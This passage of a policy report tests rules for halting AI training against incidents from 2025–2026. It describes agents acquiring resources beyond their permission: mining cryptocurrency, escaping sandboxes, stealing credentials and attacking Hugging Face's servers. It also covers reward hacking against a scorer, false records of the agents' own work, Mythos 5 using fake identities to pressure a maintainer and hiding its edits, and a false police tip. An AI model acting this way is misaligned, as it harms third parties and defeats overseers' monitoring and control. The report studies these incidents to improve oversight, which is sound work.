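Each likely failure of the clause would leave some sign in records that the Agency could collect.

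| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Owners issue blanket grants | Many grants have vague purposes, or limits far above what the agents ever use |
| Owners or agents split gains across accounts | Many accounts sit just under the ceiling and share a source of money or instructions |
| Developers inflate the norm | Typical limits rise soon after a change of default, but spending doesn't |
| Owners approve gains afterwards | Grant records have dates later than the agent's first use |
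| One exception covers almost everything | Most inquiries close under the same exception, often with the same wording |
| Inspectors stop paying attention | Inquiries get shorter, and inspectors miss test cases that the Agency has planted |
| A country hides cases | It has millions of agents but reports almost no gains outside grants |
| Revisions only ever loosen | The ceiling has risen several times, and no proposal to lower it has reached a vote |

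Blanket grants are probably the most likely failure, because customers can make them without bad faith. A busy customer will set a high limit to avoid interruptions. Stricter paperwork could make this worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions because a scope is too narrow may get used to confirming everything. The Agency would do better to compare limits with actual spending. If most agents in a product use 2% of their limits, the Agency could ask the developer to lower the default, which would fix most of the grants at once.

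A series of increases is harder to interpret, because the ceiling may need to rise several times if agents become safer and owners get better at freezing their resources. The parties should therefore check the reasons recorded for each increase. If test results barely changed and only usage grew, the parties have been treating common use as evidence of safety, whatever the procedure required.

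## Testing the trigger on incidents from 2025 and 2026

Four published incidents and two hypothetical transactions give a rough test of the baselines. Across the incidents, agents gained login details, accounts, access to servers and perhaps some cryptocurrency. The transactions are ordinary ones that no reasonable trigger should flag.

The test compares three rules. The fixed rule flags an agent that gains or spends more than $1,000 in 30 days. The moving rule flags an agent that exceeds ten times the typical monthly limit for its class of product. For this test, that limit is $300 for shopping agents and $1,000 for agents that rent computing power. The grant rule ignores amounts and flags anything an agent gains outside a grant.

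In the first ordinary case, a shopping agent finds a $1,400 laptop and the user approves the purchase. In the second, a company gives an agent $8,000 to rent chips for a month, and the agent spends $6,000.

### Cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's ROME

A team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained its coding agent ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what ROME did with the training hardware.

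The first sign of the problem came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code.

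ROME's developers gave it tools, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and graphics processors for its tasks. ROME used some of the processors for mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. The developers call such actions "instrumental side effects" of training. They responded by building new training examples in which the tasks contained security traps and the sample solutions avoided them, and they later released ROME.

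*Let It Flow* gives no date, duration or value for the mining, so the fixed and moving rules can't be applied. At the $4 per chip per hour assumed earlier, $1,000 pays for 250 hours on one chip, about 31 hours on eight chips, or 15 minutes on a thousand. A rule based on amounts would also have to specify whether to count the cost of the diverted computing power or the value of the coins.

The grant rule covers the mining, but the model clause covers it only partly. The clause defines a gain as something the agent did not have before, and ROME already had the processors. Under that definition, it gained only the outside connection and any coins it earned. The definition should also include using a granted resource for a purpose outside the grant. Otherwise, an agent with a large grant could divert all of it without acquiring anything.

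### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had a sandbox with tools for running code, and the agents shared a login to an internal store of software packages. They had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited flaws in the package store and reached the internet on 8 July. There they found login details for users of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They also stored files in a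 stranger's account on another platform and relayed traffic through an application belonging to a customer of a third company, Modal.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and staff connected the alert to the attack the next day, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

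OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. On 13 May, during training, an agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but they decided the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made the package store unavailable, OpenAI found that someone had compromised it at administrator level. It took the store offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

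The grant rule would have flagged the credential in May, nearly two months before the attack, if someone had been checking. The other two rules depend on a sum of money, and the incident doesn't have an obvious one. If test agents typically have no permission to spend anything, the moving rule's threshold of ten times their typical limit is zero, so it would flag a one-cent purchase but not the takeover of another company's servers.

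### Were the agents just cheating?

OpenAI says the agents were cheating on the test. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. During that training, it had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting its surroundings, and the behaviour became more common.

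Three outside researchers examined the incident: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

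In describing the cheating, OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. More than 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, though these were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

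The assessment had limits. OpenAI let the researchers study the agents' behaviour but not its own safeguards or response, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use. It had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it says these agents are often unreliable. It also says it made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

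If the agents wanted only a passing score, their takeover of another company's servers is weaker evidence that they would try to escape their owner's control. But it roughly fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will acquire resources even when their goal is harmless, as passing a test is. A trigger that exempted acquisitions made for harmless goals would therefore miss much of what it is supposed to catch.

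### Unclear permission in UK AISI's tests

The hardest case for the grant rule is UK AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, because the institute gave its agents internet access without specifying what they couldn't do with it. Each agent had to carry out an attack in a simulated network, for example to find protected data.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents used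 those accounts.

This began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI gives two reasons for allowing internet access, and they imply different limits. The first was to let agents download tools they needed, which clearly didn't require creating accounts for invented people. The second was to find out what a capable human attacker could do. Such an attacker might well create accounts like these, so under the second reason they were arguably allowed. UK AISI says it hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

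The grant rule therefore needs a default for actions the owner didn't mention. If the default is to allow them, the rule misses the invented identities. The model clause forbids them unless the owner recorded a grant in advance, which catches the invented identities but also flags an agent that opens a free account to download a tool. That still seems the better choice, because an unnecessary flag leads only to an inquiry. An owner could prevent many such flags by listing the kinds of account an agent may open and which outsiders it may contact.

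Clearer instructions would probably have made the attack less likely, but would not have ruled it out. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. They also note that an owner would normally put such a limit in the agent's original instructions.

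AISI's explanations partly resemble OpenAI's. The model was persistent and the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the task's scope. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated. It commonly cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were honest mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 also continued attacking in situations where, when they asked it directly,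 it said the attack would harm a real person.

For this reason, a trigger shouldn't exempt an agent for believing that its targets were simulated. A developer would have a better excuse if the testers had misled the agent. In the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic reported in September, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The grant rule would still flag that access, because nobody had granted it. The inquiry could then consider the testers' mistake before deciding on a halt.

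### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe than the ones it reported in September. Claude models used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, got around the limits of a browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

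In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing sample tasks on random webpages when it submitted an invented tip through a form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

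Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Their website had marked it as spam. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

None of the three rules covers the false tip, because Claude gained no money, account or access from it. Lying to the police about a murder may well be worse than reading a webpage without paying, but it isn't resource acquisition. An agreement would need a separate duty to report such cases. The grant rule covers the server and the restricted data. The fixed rule would apply only if the fees Claude avoided, the only part with an obvious price, exceeded $1,000.

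### Results under the three rules

| Case | Fixed rule | Moving rule | Grant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Unknown, because nobody published a value | Unknown, for the same reason | Caught, if the rule covers misuse of granted hardware |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Missed, unless credentials have a set price | Missed, for the same reason | Caught |
| UK AISI's tests | Missed | Missed | Caught, if anything not granted is forbidden |
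| Anthropic's October report | Probably missed | Probably missed | Caught, except for the false tip |
| Approved $1,400 laptop | False alarm | Passed | Passed |
| $6,000 of chips on an $8,000 budget | False alarm | Passed | Passed |

The rules give different results for the incidents because most of what the agents gained has no price. A free account costs nothing, and a stolen password is worth whatever it gives access to. An agreement could assign standard prices, but the result would depend on the price list. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in one place, which would exceed the fixed limit at $100 each but not at $50.

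The fixed rule flags both ordinary cases because it applies regardless of the product or the user's approval. The moving rule passes both because the $1,400 laptop is below its $3,000 limit for shopping agents and the $6,000 rental is below its $10,000 limit for agents that rent computing power. If the typical limit had been $500 a year earlier, however, the same rental would have set off a false alarm then. The grant rule passes both cases on any date, because the user approved the laptop and the company set the budget.

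These results are biased towards the grant rule because companies discovered the incidents when agents did something forbidden or suspicious. The moving rule is meant for agents that gather a great deal of power entirely within their grants, like the one that rented a thousand servers, and those agents would probably not appear in any incident report.

### Would the model clause have halted training?

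For a halt, the model clause also requires concealment or resistance by the agent, or a repeat rate above 5% in recreated runs.

Mythos 5 meets both conditions. It edited its activity on the software project to look harmless, and it took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, well above 5%. The clause would have halted further training of Mythos 5 and of models built from it. The halt might still have been a false alarm in the sense used here, since UK AISI says no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

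The OpenAI case is less clear because the clause doesn't specify whom an agent must hide a gain from, and the agents tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer but rarely from people. The clause should cover hiding gains from automatic scorers and monitors, because inspectors depend on the same records.

The 5% condition also depends on which runs the inspectors recreate. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But suppose OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among the agents, and 93% of the attackers had tasks no model has solved, the same as the share of such tasks on the message board. Then about 15% of the agents with unsolved tasks joined the attack, compared with 0.3% of the others. A developer would therefore want inspectors to recreate runs from a sample of all the tasks, while a worried government would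 want them to use the unsolved ones.

The choice of settings could matter even more. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in commercial products. An agent running alone couldn't repeat an attack that depended on hundreds of agents sharing information. But a recreation that starts just before the decisive act will produce a far higher rate than one that starts from the beginning. When Järviniemi and colleagues started models at that point, most of them often continued the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken unsanctioned action in only one of its 35 original runs.

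The repeat condition therefore needs to be more specific:

> (b) the model repeats the act in more than 5% of runs that start from the original instructions, with the same kind of task, the same tools and safeguards, and the same number of agents.

Newer models may still pass this test because they recognise it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was evaluating its alignment. An inquiry therefore shouldn't end because a model that knows it is in a test has a low attack rate, though a high rate in recreated runs is still good evidence for a halt.

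The other two incidents would lead to inquiries with uncertain results. ROME's mining recurred across several training runs, but its developers don't give a rate. For the cases in Anthropic's October report, the Agency would have to recreate the runs, probably starting with those in which Claude reached restricted data.

### What stopped in practice

OpenAI came closest to the halt described in the model clause. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down all work using the research model family involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. No agreement required this, but it closely matches what the clause would have required for that model. The clause would also have required a decision about GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

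The resumption was gradual. OpenAI decides case by case which models can run again and for what work. It also restricts network access and has added monitoring. That is more cautious than its response earlier in July, when it restarted cyber tests two days after discovering that the package store had been compromised. Under the clause, training could not have resumed until an outside agency confirmed that OpenAI had corrected the cause.

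The other organisations restricted testing. UK AISI stopped the related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models, and it now requires a specific justification for giving test agents internet access. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic had already introduced an automatic check that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

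Better monitoring might have prevented more harm than a halt. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out, a mistake connected Anthropic's and Meta's to the internet, and AISI connected its own on purpose. He said the common factor was that "they weren't being monitored". A halt trigger also depends on monitoring, because people can't apply it to a gain they haven't noticed.

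Governments were involved in several of these cases. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each US agency whose website was affected. UK AISI, a government body, called the behaviour it found "possible, sustained, and new", but in its incident report it recommends tighter control of tests and better cybersecurity, not a wider halt to training.
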